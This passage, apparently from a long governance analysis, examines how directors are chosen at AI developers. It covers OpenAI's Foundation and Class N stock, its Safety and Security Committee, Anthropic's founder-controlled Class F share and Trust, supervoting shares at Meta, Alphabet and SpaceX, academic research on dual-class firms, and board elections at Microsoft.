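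In May 2025, while the plan was still vague, law professor Jill Horwitz asked whether investors would have a say in choosing the for-profit's directors. Michael Dorff, another law professor quoted by Engadget, described ways for the nonprofit to keep control. It could hold a majority of the shares, though that majority would probably shrink as the company issued more, or it could hold a special class of stock with its own right to elect directors, which would be more stable. OpenAI chose the special class and gave it the right to elect every director, rather than the majority Dorff had described.

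The Class N stock also carries vetoes that protect the appointment power. The Group needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its corporate governance guidelines or the part of its charter that states the mission
- sell the company or its material assets
- issue more Class N stock
- create other stock that votes on the election of directors, with an exception for some issues of Class B common stock
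- change its charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder

The exception for Class B stock is a little puzzling because it suggests that those shares carry some kind of vote on directors. This may be a vote to remove directors, or one that would arise if the Foundation gave up its Class N stock.

Not For Private Gain, citing the Group's certificate, reports that shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote, but that those other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share has one vote and the threshold covers all shares, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes at closing would have required 66.7% of the shares, out of the 74% that the Foundation did not own. That is about nine in ten of the other shares, so Microsoft could have blocked a removal by withholding its votes.

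The Foundation's share has probably fallen since then. In its September 2026 compliance review, Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates it at 22.3% if all of the $122 billion OpenAI raised in March went into new shares. On that estimate, holders of about 86% of the other shares would have to support removing a director. The critics worry that investors could use this power against directors who take the mission too seriously. This would be possible but difficult, and the Foundation alone would choose the replacements. Investors would be more likely to influence directors by threatening a removal than by carrying one out.

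The Foundation's own board has the power to give up the Class N stock. California must receive at least 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control, a change in the Group's mission, or a charter amendment that takes away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially weakens the Class N stock. The notice must include all material facts, and the Foundation must pay the reasonable costs of any experts the attorney general hires to review it. Moving either headquarters out of California requires the same notice. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant governance changes, though Jennings's announcement does not give a number of days.

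The California agreement gives the attorney general three weeks to object to these changes, negotiate or prepare a lawsuit, but it does not give him a veto. The three weeks should be enough to stop the Foundation from quietly surrendering control. The notice rule does not cover appointing individual directors, so the Foundation could replace much of either board without giving notice.

### Who sits on the two boards

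In early September 2026, nine of the Foundation's ten directors also served on the Group's board. After Paul Christiano's appointment later that month, nine of the eleven did. The table also lists the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain found among the ten directors who preceded him.

| Foundation director | On the Group's board? | Commercial tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
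| Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Yes | Has investments in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone, retired US Army general | Yes | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
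| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Zico Kolter, chair of the Safety and Security Committee | No, non-voting observer | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No, non-voting observer | Joined after the review |

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Vélez founded Nubank, a digital bank, and Vince runs BNY, a financial services company. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement, Taylor said their experience would be invaluable as OpenAI served more businesses and people. This sounds more like a reason to put them on the Group's board than on the charity's. The announcement also cited their philanthropy. Vince was once chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs, which could help him oversee a company that takes large risks, but neither he nor Vélez has a background in AI safety.

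Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, working on how to make AI systems act as people intend. The OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and said it wanted people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions. He was previously a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which now lacks this kind of expertise.

Christiano is also a senior technical advisor at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models. The announcement says he will recuse himself there from all OpenAI-related matters and all model evaluations. The government therefore loses his help with evaluations, the work he knows best. The recusal applies only to his government work, so he can still deal with OpenAI's models on the committee. It includes evaluations of other companies' models, presumably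 because a director of OpenAI's charity should not judge OpenAI's competitors.

Christiano's appointment also came shortly before Delaware's deadline of late October 2026 for having at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who do not sit on the Group's board. Kolter and Christiano meet that requirement. California's wording is slightly different and requires "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" means already a director in October 2025, Christiano does not count, and a longer-serving director would have to leave the Group's board. OpenAI seemed to expect something like this when it wrote that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only the charity. On either reading, the Foundation now has two directors with no vote at the Group, which was the main purpose of the condition.

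### What the Safety and Security Committee can block

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, which chooses the committee's members. In September 2024 OpenAI named D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members alongside Kolter, the chair. Kolter was still chair when OpenAI restructured, and both attorneys general agreed to his staying on. Christiano joined in 2026. Every member except the chair can also serve on the Group's board.

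The committee oversees OpenAI's safety and security practices in developing and deploying models. It can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own release standards. For example, if a new model scores just below the company's threshold for dangerous cyber capability but the committee doubts that the test was hard enough, it can hold the model back without showing that the model crossed the threshold. Kolter has testified that the committee formally asked for delays twice.

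A committee of one corporation normally cannot give orders to another corporation, even if the first controls the second. California therefore required the Foundation and the Group to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the Group's actions on safety and security. The attorney general must receive the contract, any material amendments, and advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. These disclosures make it harder for the Group to weaken the committee in private.

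Investors cannot directly change the committee. They cannot vote on its members, and removing a director from the Group's board would not remove that person from the Foundation's board or the committee. For example, if two-thirds of the shareholders voted Nakasone off the Group's board after he helped to block a release, he could stay on the committee. Members of a safety committee of the Group's own board would not have this protection.

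On safety and security issues, the Group's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission, without the usual balancing against stockholders' interests. They may not, for example, count a billion dollars of lost sales as a reason to launch a model that worries the committee. But a director who wants to launch it can often find a reason that fits the mission, such as that a delay would harm humanity by giving the lead to a less careful developer.

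The extent of the committee's powers is unclear. The board's September 2024 resolution defining them is not public, and neither is the contract with the Group. The California agreement mentions oversight of model development, but its specific power to halt applies to releases, which leaves open whether the committee could stop a training run or the internal use of an unreleased model. Not For Private Gain asks OpenAI to publish both documents. This seems a modest request, since outsiders cannot otherwise tell what the committee has a right to approve.

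The committee's resources are another weak point. The same review found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the Group, and the Foundation had not appointed a chief executive. A handful of part-time directors would struggle to check the work of thousands of employees without help. The Group must supply the people and technology that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and if the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable. But much of the help the committee could get this way would come from employees of the company it is checking.

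### The same people on both sides

The main objection to the arrangement is that the boards overlap. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", since he saw no sign that it had ever made the business follow its values. That goes a little too far, because the nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in November 2023, though he was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). But the objection to the overlap does not depend on what an earlier board did.

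If Kolter and Christiano lost confidence in the Group's directors and wanted the Foundation to replace them, they would need six votes, assuming that all eleven Foundation directors voted and a simple majority decided. At least four of the other nine directors, who all sit on the Group's board, would therefore have to vote against themselves or their colleagues. Altman is one of the nine, so the chief executive helps to choose the directors who supervise him. The California agreement does not specifically stop him from voting on those appointments, although his duties to the charity and OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies might require him to step aside.

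Not For Private Gain goes further, arguing that if most of the Foundation's directors are loyal mainly to the Group, their appointment power does little to keep the company to its mission. The power would mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover bid by Elon Musk.

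OpenAI says the overlap avoids "fragmented governance" and keeps the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success moving together. This argument has some merit, because a separate charity board would know much less about the company's models and plans, and might hear of a problem only after the Group had made its decision. Directors who attend both sets of meetings cannot claim they were uninformed. Kolter gets much of the same information without a vote on the Group's board, because he may observe all meetings of that board and its committees and must receive whatever its directors receive on safety.

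On safety and security, directors of both the charity and the Group are legally required to put the mission first, so in principle the two roles don't conflict. The duties differ on questions such as pricing or acquisitions, where the Group's directors must also weigh stockholders' interests. Anyone serving on both boards must take annual training on these duties from the Group's compliance chief and outside lawyers.

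This reply depends on the directors agreeing about which questions concern safety. Spending less on monitoring models during tests could count as a safety decision or a budget decision, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it distinguishes the two. Not For Private Gain adds that the mission-only rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, though a company might well lobby against a safety law because the law would cost it money. The nine shared directors would often decide which duty applied.

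Six of the ten directors in the September review had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. California requires a majority of the Group's board to be independent but lets that board decide who qualifies, except that employees and managers cannot. Some of the ties look fairly harmless. For example, a bank that uses ChatGPT has little to gain from a reckless launch and could suffer if the model failed. Investments in OpenAI's suppliers are more troubling because they may gain value whenever OpenAI expands. When the agreement came out, OpenAI did not answer a request for details of the safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

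The Foundation also has money at stake. The critics put its holding at close to $200 billion in 2026. It also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the Group's share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI presents this as a benefit because the Foundation will have more to give away if the company succeeds. Not For Private Gain argues that the warrant could make the Foundation favour speed and could bias the committee's decisions about releases. Anthropic's trustees have no such incentive. The Foundation's directors would not keep the gains themselves, but people who run a charity can still strongly want it to have another hundred billion dollars.

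The overlap between the two boards weakens the appointment power more than the committee's veto. The Foundation is unlikely to dismiss the Group's board, which is made up of nine of the Foundation's eleven directors. The committee is smaller, has a chair from outside the Group's board, and can stop one release without replacing anybody, but the full Foundation board still chooses the committee's members. The attorneys general required only two people to stay off the Group's board. They could have reduced the problem by requiring this of most of the committee or most of the Foundation's board.

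### Investors and a possible listing

Microsoft and OpenAI's other investors cannot appoint anyone to the Group's board under the present terms. Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board before the restructuring either. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 negotiated a right to turn their money into debt unless OpenAI became a more conventional company. They got ordinary shares with no cap on profits, but no vote on appointing directors. The lack of a vote has not kept large investors away. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, completed a $41 billion investment two months after the restructuring.

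Investors have other kinds of influence. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verified arrival of AGI, whichever came first, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. OpenAI also needs regular new funding, so it has to listen to the people who provide it. The Class N stock keeps investors from replacing the board, but the directors still know that delaying a product could hurt the next funding round.

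In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC, a step toward listing its shares. It said a listing "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*. In September, Altman ruled out a listing in 2026 and cited safety concerns about increasingly capable AI, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*. OpenAI reportedly raised about $11 billion more in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It has not announced a date, an exchange or a share price for the listing.

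If OpenAI lists with the Class N stock unchanged, the public will be able to buy a share of its profits but will have no part in appointing its directors. The Foundation would have all the votes for directors, which would make the Group a controlled company. Even if the stock exchange excused the Group from its own rules on independent directors, California's conditions would still require a majority of independent directors on the board and only independent directors on the nominating, pay and audit committees. OpenAI therefore could not put Altman on its nominating committee, although Anthropic put its president on the equivalent committee. Altman would still sit on the Foundation's board, which appoints the Group's directors.

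The agreement with California lasts until both sides agree in writing to terminate it, so a listing alone would not end it. But underwriters or new investors might ask for changes to the Class N stock or to the committee's contract, and the Foundation's board could agree to them after giving notice. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm in advance that the stock and the contract will remain in place. Until OpenAI publishes its prospectus, investors and the public know only the present terms.

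## Choice by founders with extra votes

At Meta and Alphabet, founders can elect the whole board because their shares carry extra votes. Anthropic's seven co-founders have narrower power through their company, Founder LLC, which holds the single Class F share. That share carries 50.1% of general shareholder votes but no vote on the directors the Trust elects. Supporters of founder control think the people who built a company are the right ones to choose its board, though the board's job includes supervising them.

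### The case for founders

Founders usually understand their technology better than the outsiders who might otherwise pick the board. Gulf News' *Who are the seven founders worth nearly $20b each after Anthropic’s IPO* describes the backgrounds of Anthropic's seven. Jared Kaplan's research helped to show how a model's performance changes with its size, training data and computing power. Chris Olah leads the company's research into what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, and Daniela Amodei was OpenAI's vice-president for safety and policy. People with this experience can probably judge an ambiguous safety test result for themselves, whereas trustees from health charities, foreign policy and central banking would need advice.

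Founders may also care more about the company's purpose than people who join later. According to a Reuters account of a draft prospectus, carried by The Straits Times as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, Anthropic calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They left OpenAI in 2020 and have stayed together since. They have pledged 80% of their personal Anthropic shares to charity, so they would keep only a fraction of the gains from a reckless launch.

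Founders with enough votes can accept losses that investors would resist. If Anthropic delayed a model for three months over a doubtful safety test, it would lose revenue and perhaps customers. Shareholders might try to replace the directors responsible, but they could not outvote the founders. Larry Page made a similar argument in a letter in Google's 2004 prospectus, writing that outside pressure too often tempts companies to sacrifice long-term opportunities to meet quarterly expectations. He told new investors that they would have little influence over strategic decisions.

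Page compared Google to newspaper companies, where extra votes had helped owners keep up serious reporting when profits fell. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also traces part of Anthropic's design to the New York Times. A family trust holds most of the class of New York Times stock that elects about 70% of the board, and other shareholders elect the rest. Anthropic's board has a similar split, except that trustees choose the majority and the founders control the minority.

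Anthropic's draft prospectus offers some evidence that its founders will give up money. It says the company restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at cybersecurity, and chose not to build image and video generators to save computing power for research and safety priorities. These are sacrifices, though skipping image generation could also be good business for a company that sells mostly to programmers and firms. Anthropic also made both decisions before its founders had any extra votes, so the decisions show what the founders wanted to do but not that they needed 50.1% of the votes to do it.

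### What the Class F share votes on

Under Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Class F share carries votes on all matters put to stockholders generally, including elections for the three of seven directors whom the Trust does not choose. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold two of those seats, and the draft that Reuters saw did not name the third director. The share has no claim on profits, and it keeps 50.1% of the vote however many Class A shares Anthropic issues. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* quotes the company's warning that Class A buyers cannot change the outcome of a director election "regardless of how they vote".

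The listing seems to have moved one seat from investors to the founders. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the company's certificate of incorporation as it stood in early October. At that time, common shareholders elected two directors, the Trust elected four, and holders of voting preferred stock, the kind that venture investors usually buy, elected the seventh, Yasmin Razavi of the venture firm Spark Capital. The new structure reserves no seat for investors, so the founders' share also decides who fills that seat.

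Apart from electing directors, the founders' share of the votes works mostly as a veto. Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger or a charter amendment before shareholders vote on it. The founders can therefore block a sale of the company, but they cannot complete one unless at least one director from the Trust's four seats joins the other three. The veto could protect safety work from a buyer who planned to cut it. Shareholders can usually change bylaws without the board, so unless Anthropic's charter sets a higher threshold, the founders may be able to rewrite some of the company's internal rules by themselves.

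The share also strengthens the founders against the Trust. *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic planned the new votes to balance the Trust's powers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had just left the Trust to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer, which left it short of people, with three trustees. His move straight into management gives some support to critics who think the Trust and management are too close.

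### Who belongs to Founder LLC and what ends its control

The members of Founder LLC are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each has one vote regardless of how many shares he or she owns, and any four can decide how to vote the Class F share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela therefore need the support of two other members. The Legal 500 reports that if the members cannot agree, the Class F votes are split in the same proportion as all the other votes. For example, if one member had left and the other six were evenly divided over a board candidate who had 60% of the other votes, the candidate would also receive 60% of the Class F votes. The Class A shareholders would in effect have decided the election.

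Not everyone who helped start Anthropic belongs to the group of founders with extra votes. Benjamin Mann has worked there since January 2021, and the prospectus acknowledges that people often call him a co-founder, but he is not a member. When Dina (2026) covered his omission in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, the company said it was "still fair to refer to him as a cofounder".

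Members lose their places if they quit, die, sell too many shares or are removed for cause. In a dispute over safety, a founder who resigned in protest would therefore lose the vote just when it might be most useful, while one whom the board dismissed without cause might keep it, since Reuters does not list that as a reason for losing a place. The draft also mentions the co-founders' successors, so new people can apparently take over some of the places.

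Founder control has no fixed end date. It begins to end only when two or fewer members remain, and the process then takes about 18 months, with a 90-day wait followed by a 450-day transition. Three members would have the same 50.1% share as seven. thezvi expects that share to last until well after Anthropic expects the singularity, the point at which AI begins to improve too fast for people to follow. If that is right, the founders will have their extra votes during all the decisions that worry people most, and the classified board that follows will matter much less.

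### The gap between ownership and votes

After the offering, each founder had between 237 million and 241 million shares, according to Financial Express, or 1.67 billion for all seven. The count includes some options and restricted stock units, which are rights to receive shares later. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026), a blog post, puts the company's total at about 13.2 billion shares. Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed that the underwriters had bought another 147 million, which brings the total to about 13.35 billion. On these figures, the founders own about 12.5% of the company.

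The seven founders each have about 3.2% of the Class A shares, or about 22.4% together. Class A shares carry 49.9% of general votes, so the founders' own shares give them about 11.2%. Adding the Class F share's 50.1% brings them to about 61% of general votes when all seven vote the same way.

| Holders | Share of the company | Share of general votes |
|---|---|---|
| The seven co-founders | About 12.5% | About 61% |
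| Other Class A holders | About 43% | About 39% |
| Class N holders | About 44% | None |

The ownership figures in the last two rows are rough because they depend on a rounded percentage and a blogger's share count, but they still show how much Class N stock increases the founders' voting power. Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, and seven technology companies paid $26 billion for another 313 million of them alongside the offering. Because these shares carry no general votes, the founders' 12.5% of the company would give them about 22% of the votes even without the Class F share.

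Dario Amodei alone owns about 1.8% of Anthropic. A person close to the company told Weinberg and Pau the figure was roughly 2%, which they called one of the smallest stakes in recent decades for a founder taking a company public as its chief executive.

The gap between the founders' ownership and their voting power could also grow. If they gave away 80% of their shares and kept their places in Founder LLC, they would own about 2.5% of the company and still have at least 50.1% of the votes. The rule against selling too many shares might prevent this, but a gift may not count as a sale. Amodei already has irrevocable proxies to vote 4.6 million shares that belong to donor-advised funds (accounts for charitable giving), so a founder can give away the value of some shares and keep their votes.

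### Meta, Alphabet, SpaceX and Thinking Machines

Meta and Alphabet give their founders shares with ten votes each. If a founder's ten-vote shares make up a fraction *x* of a company and everyone else has one vote per share, the founder has 10*x* votes against 1 − *x* for the others. This is a majority once *x* exceeds one eleventh, or about 9.1%. A founder with 13.5% of the shares has about 61% of the votes, nearly the same share as Anthropic's seven founders have together.

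Weinberg and Pau report that Zuckerberg controls more than half of Meta's votes with less than 15% of its shares. His position is much stronger than that of Anthropic's founders because he can elect every director without anyone else's agreement. Meta has no trust that elects directors.

Meta is also making it easier for Zuckerberg to keep control with a smaller stake. In October 2026 it announced that shareholders would receive one new non-voting Class C share for each share they held. Zuckerberg could then sell all his Class C shares, halving his stake without losing any votes. If he started with 13.5%, he would end with less than 7%, below the 9.1% that a simple ten-vote structure requires for majority control. A shareholder has challenged the plan in the Delaware Court of Chancery. The Legal 500 predicts that Meta will do better there than Cloudflare, an internet company, because Zuckerberg's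 control was already in Meta's charter. Cloudflare's founders tried to add this kind of protection seven years after the company listed.

Alphabet has had three classes of stock since 2014, with one vote, ten votes or no votes per share. Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin own well under a fifth of the company but together have slightly more than half of the votes. Neither has a majority alone. Neither is the chief executive, so they can at least supervise someone other than themselves. But when they agree, the chief executive cannot turn to other shareholders to outvote them.

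SpaceX gave Elon Musk supervoting shares before its listing in June 2026. Because SpaceX owns xAI, those shares also give him power over xAI. Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, so, as at Meta, the board supervises someone who has extra votes in electing it. The Straits Times contrasts the listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's plan to spread power among seven people.

Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, but founders would still have a large say in who sits on the independent board committees it calls for. At Meta, Zuckerberg could vote out a committee member who upset him. Anthropic's safety and risk committee has better protection from its founders because, according to loops, the Trust elected both its members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell.

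Mira Murati reportedly has more direct control over the board of Thinking Machines, the AI company she founded after leaving OpenAI and runs as chief executive. The Information and other outlets reported in 2025 that her board vote outweighs those of all the other directors combined. On a five-member board, for example, she might have five votes to the others' four. Investors could replace all four and she would still outvote them, so it is almost irrelevant who elects the other directors.

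Anthropic has had a mild form of founder control through extra votes. According to loops, the certificate in force before the listing let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tied board vote. One of the Trust's four board seats was empty at the time, so he would have decided any vote that split the Trust's three directors from the other three. loops expected Anthropic to amend the certificate again before the offering, so the tie-break may be gone, but if it remains, filling the empty seat is more urgent than it seems.

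### Research on supervoting shares

Economists have mostly studied how extra votes affect shareholders' wealth. The worry is that if a controller owns a fraction *α* of a company, a decision that reduces the company's value by *L* costs the controller only *αL*. The controller benefits from the decision whenever its personal value to them, *B*, is greater than *αL*. If a decision reduces a company's value by $10 billion, a founder who owns half of the company loses $5 billion, while one who owns 1.8% loses $180 million.

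In *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019), law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel apply this reasoning to American dual-class companies, whose share classes have unequal votes. They examined the companies' governance documents to see how little equity a controller could own without losing control. In a substantial majority of the companies, a controller could keep control with less than 10% of the equity, and in a sizeable fraction with less than 5%. Bebchuk and Kastiel conclude that the risks to other investors rise as the controller's stake falls, because the controller bears less of the damage and still cannot be outvoted.

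In *Extreme Governance* (2010), Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick found a pattern consistent with this in data on American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. Companies were worth more relative to their assets when insiders had a larger share of the profits, and less when insiders had a larger share of the votes. On that evidence, the 61% and 12.5% at Anthropic would be a reason for investors to pay a little less.

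Time since listing seems to matter too. In *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018), Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste matched dual-class companies with similar single-class companies and followed both after listing. The dual-class companies began with higher valuations, but on average the advantage disappeared within six to nine years. Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, reported in his 2018 speech *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* that seven or more years after listing, companies whose founders had extra votes forever traded at a significant discount to companies whose extra votes would expire. A plausible explanation is that a founder's vision is worth most at the start, and that the founder keeps control after the company needs somebody else. But companies that accept an expiry date may differ in other ways from those that refuse one.

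In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Bebchuk and Kastiel proposed that extra votes should expire after a fixed period, such as ten years, unless the other shareholders vote to keep them. Anthropic's Class F share does not meet this standard because it ends when enough people leave, whatever the other shareholders think.

None of these studies measures safety, and their results do not easily apply to it. Share prices do not reflect most of the harm a company does to outsiders. If a founder held back a profitable model that might have helped someone build a weapon, the company's value could fall, and the decision would appear in such a study as a cost of founder control.

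The inequality can also favor either caution or recklessness. A three-month delay that cost Anthropic 1% of its roughly $1.1 trillion market value would cost shareholders about $11 billion, of which the founders would bear about $1.4 billion. Their small stake limits their losses from being cautious, if *B* is their relief at avoiding a disaster, or from being reckless, if *B* is the satisfaction of reaching a milestone before OpenAI. The research gives good reason to think that founders with small stakes will follow their own preferences, but it doesn't predict what those preferences will be.

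Six to nine years after Anthropic's listing would be between 2032 and 2035. If the most dangerous decisions about AI come before then, a decline in the value of founder control in those years would also come too late to be much use in judging them.

### Founders who change course

A founder with most of the votes might change his mind about safety because he becomes convinced that a rival is about to win, or because he gets used to risks that once alarmed him. If he does, the other shareholders can't vote him out. At Meta, for example, they couldn't vote Mark Zuckerberg off the board without his support.

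Investors sometimes push for caution rather than speed. At Meta, shareholder activists tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, according to The Straits Times. The founder's votes meant that the company could ignore the activists, though nobody can be sure that their proposals would have prevented the harm.

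Defenders of founder control reply that somebody has to have the votes, and that the likely alternative is large investors who want growth. At Anthropic, without the Class F share, Class A holders other than the founders would have about 78% of the general votes. They could elect three directors, and they might welcome a takeover by a less careful rival or help weaken the Trust. This is a serious reply, although the Trust already keeps investors from choosing most of the board. Meta and SpaceX have no such trust, so the founder's votes are the directors' main protection from stock market pressure, but a founder who goes wrong is also hardest to stop at those companies.

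Anthropic's founders are easier to restrain, at least until they and the employees override the Trust. But if a board majority dismissed Dario Amodei as chief executive, he would probably remain a director, because his fellow founders could keep electing him.

Extra votes also do not remove pressure from competitors and suppliers. According to thezvi, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company says it will lose to its rivals if it fails. It has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and it cannot cancel most of its cloud contracts. Founders with 61% of the votes can disregard a fund manager's complaint about a delayed launch, but they still have to pay for the computers. thezvi also interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does. Even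 if the founders are sincere about this, their control protects the public only to the extent that their judgement about the race is right.

Bebchuk and Kastiel's renewal vote would let someone else review that judgement. At an AI developer, however, shareholders could use the vote to remove founders they considered too careful. Anthropic could avoid this by letting the Trust's members decide every few years whether the Class F share should continue. Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX would first have to create a body to make such a decision.

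## Choice by shareholders in proportion to their stakes

Under one share, one vote, a founder who owns 12.5% of a company casts 12.5% of the votes for its directors, and the other shareholders can replace the board if they dislike its decisions. Microsoft is the clearest example among the large AI developers. Supporters of the rule think the people who lose money from a board's mistakes should choose the board.

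### The case for one vote per share

Shareholders get whatever remains after a company pays its employees' wages and its lenders' interest, so they gain or lose most from the directors' decisions. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued in *Voting in Corporate Law* (1983) that this gives shareholders the best incentive to choose directors well, and that their votes should therefore be proportional to their stakes. A founder with a small stake would then have to persuade other shareholders before taking a decision that could cost them money.

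The Council of Institutional Investors, an association of American pension funds and other large investors, has supported one share, one vote since its founding in 1985. Public pension officials have an extra reason to want a vote, because they often can't sell their shares. A fund that tracks a stock index has to hold the companies in the index, whatever its managers think of those companies' boards.

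In *State Officials' Letter to Asset Managers*, Cohen, Ma and colleagues (2025) told BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, that the largest holdings are "structurally inescapable" for many institutions, since the top 100 companies make up more than 70% of the value of the US market. The seventeen financial officials, mostly state treasurers, wanted long-term owners to vote and to press boards about risks, because those owners bear the consequences when companies manage risks badly. Public officials disagree about how investors should use their votes. The seventeen were answering a letter from signatories of a rival group, the State Financial Officers Foundation, whom they accused of wanting fund managers to be passive.

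Some officials also think shareholders' existing rights are shrinking. The Illinois Treasurer's *Joint Letter to SEC Chair Paul Atkins November 2025* (2025) complained that the SEC had repeatedly bypassed formal rulemaking and public comment when changing shareholders' rights to engage with companies.

### What public officials asked of Anthropic

Before Anthropic listed, officials from five states asked it for clearer risk plans and more accountability to shareholders. In October 2026, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked the company to postpone the listing until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development. Dario Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Levine argued that Anthropic should be just as cautious about the timing of its offering.

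Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* reports that the city's pension funds provide benefits to more than 750,000 people and had about $330 billion in assets. About $7 million, or 0.002%, was in Anthropic. That stake alone would be a weak basis for telling the company what to do. But the funds track the Russell 3000, an index of American shares, and Levine's office expected them to become long-term investors automatically once Anthropic joined it. City workers would then own part of the company through the funds, although the city's comptroller had opposed its listing.

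Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about Levine's letter, according to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*. Trading began five weeks later. If the officials wanted accountability through board elections, they did not get it, because Class A shareholders can't outvote the founders or the Trust.

Investors did better on access to the courts. In June 2026, Kyle Seeley, head of stewardship at the New York State Common Retirement Fund, said that many of his concerns about the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would go away if the companies avoided Texas, where SpaceX had moved. Some shareholder activists wanted both companies to stay in Delaware because its law protects shareholders' ability to sue, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). Anthropic did stay in Delaware. The right to sue matters more when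 shareholders have little voting power, but Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which makes it hard to sue for balancing profit and safety badly.

### How Microsoft elects its board

Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, so its investors could replace the whole board at one annual meeting, but in practice the board chooses the candidates. Its Governance and Nominating Committee, made up of independent directors, considers suggestions from many sources. Microsoft invites shareholders to propose names, but the committee does not have to accept them.

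Microsoft's shareholders elect directors by majority vote. At the December 2025 meeting, each candidate needed a majority of the votes cast, and abstentions and shares whose owners gave no voting instructions had no effect, according to Microsoft (2025). The board nominated 12 candidates for the 12 seats, 11 of them independent, and shareholders elected them all.

Brokers at that meeting held 1.14 billion shares whose owners had given them no instructions, about 18% of the shares represented, based on figures Microsoft (2025) filed with the SEC. That left roughly 5.2 billion shares, so a director needed a little over 2.5 billion votes to win if few holders abstained. This is much harder than winning under plurality voting, but with no rival candidates, shareholders can reject a candidate and still can't choose someone else.

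The next election, due on 8 December 2026, also shows the board's control over the choice, because shareholders will again have only as many candidates as seats. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, reported that the company had nominated Collison, president of the payments company Stripe. Hugh Johnston, who chairs the audit committee, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, are leaving. Emma Walmsley then withdrew too, and the board will shrink to 11 members, according to AktienCheck's *Microsoft Aktie*.

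Microsoft has no board committee devoted to AI safety. Microsoft's *Board Committees* lists committees for pay and for governance and nominations, plus an Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee, which oversees the company's policies on responsible AI. This committee's members are independent of management, but its remit is far wider than that of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. Microsoft did not sign the White House accord, so it has not promised to create a separate committee for its models.

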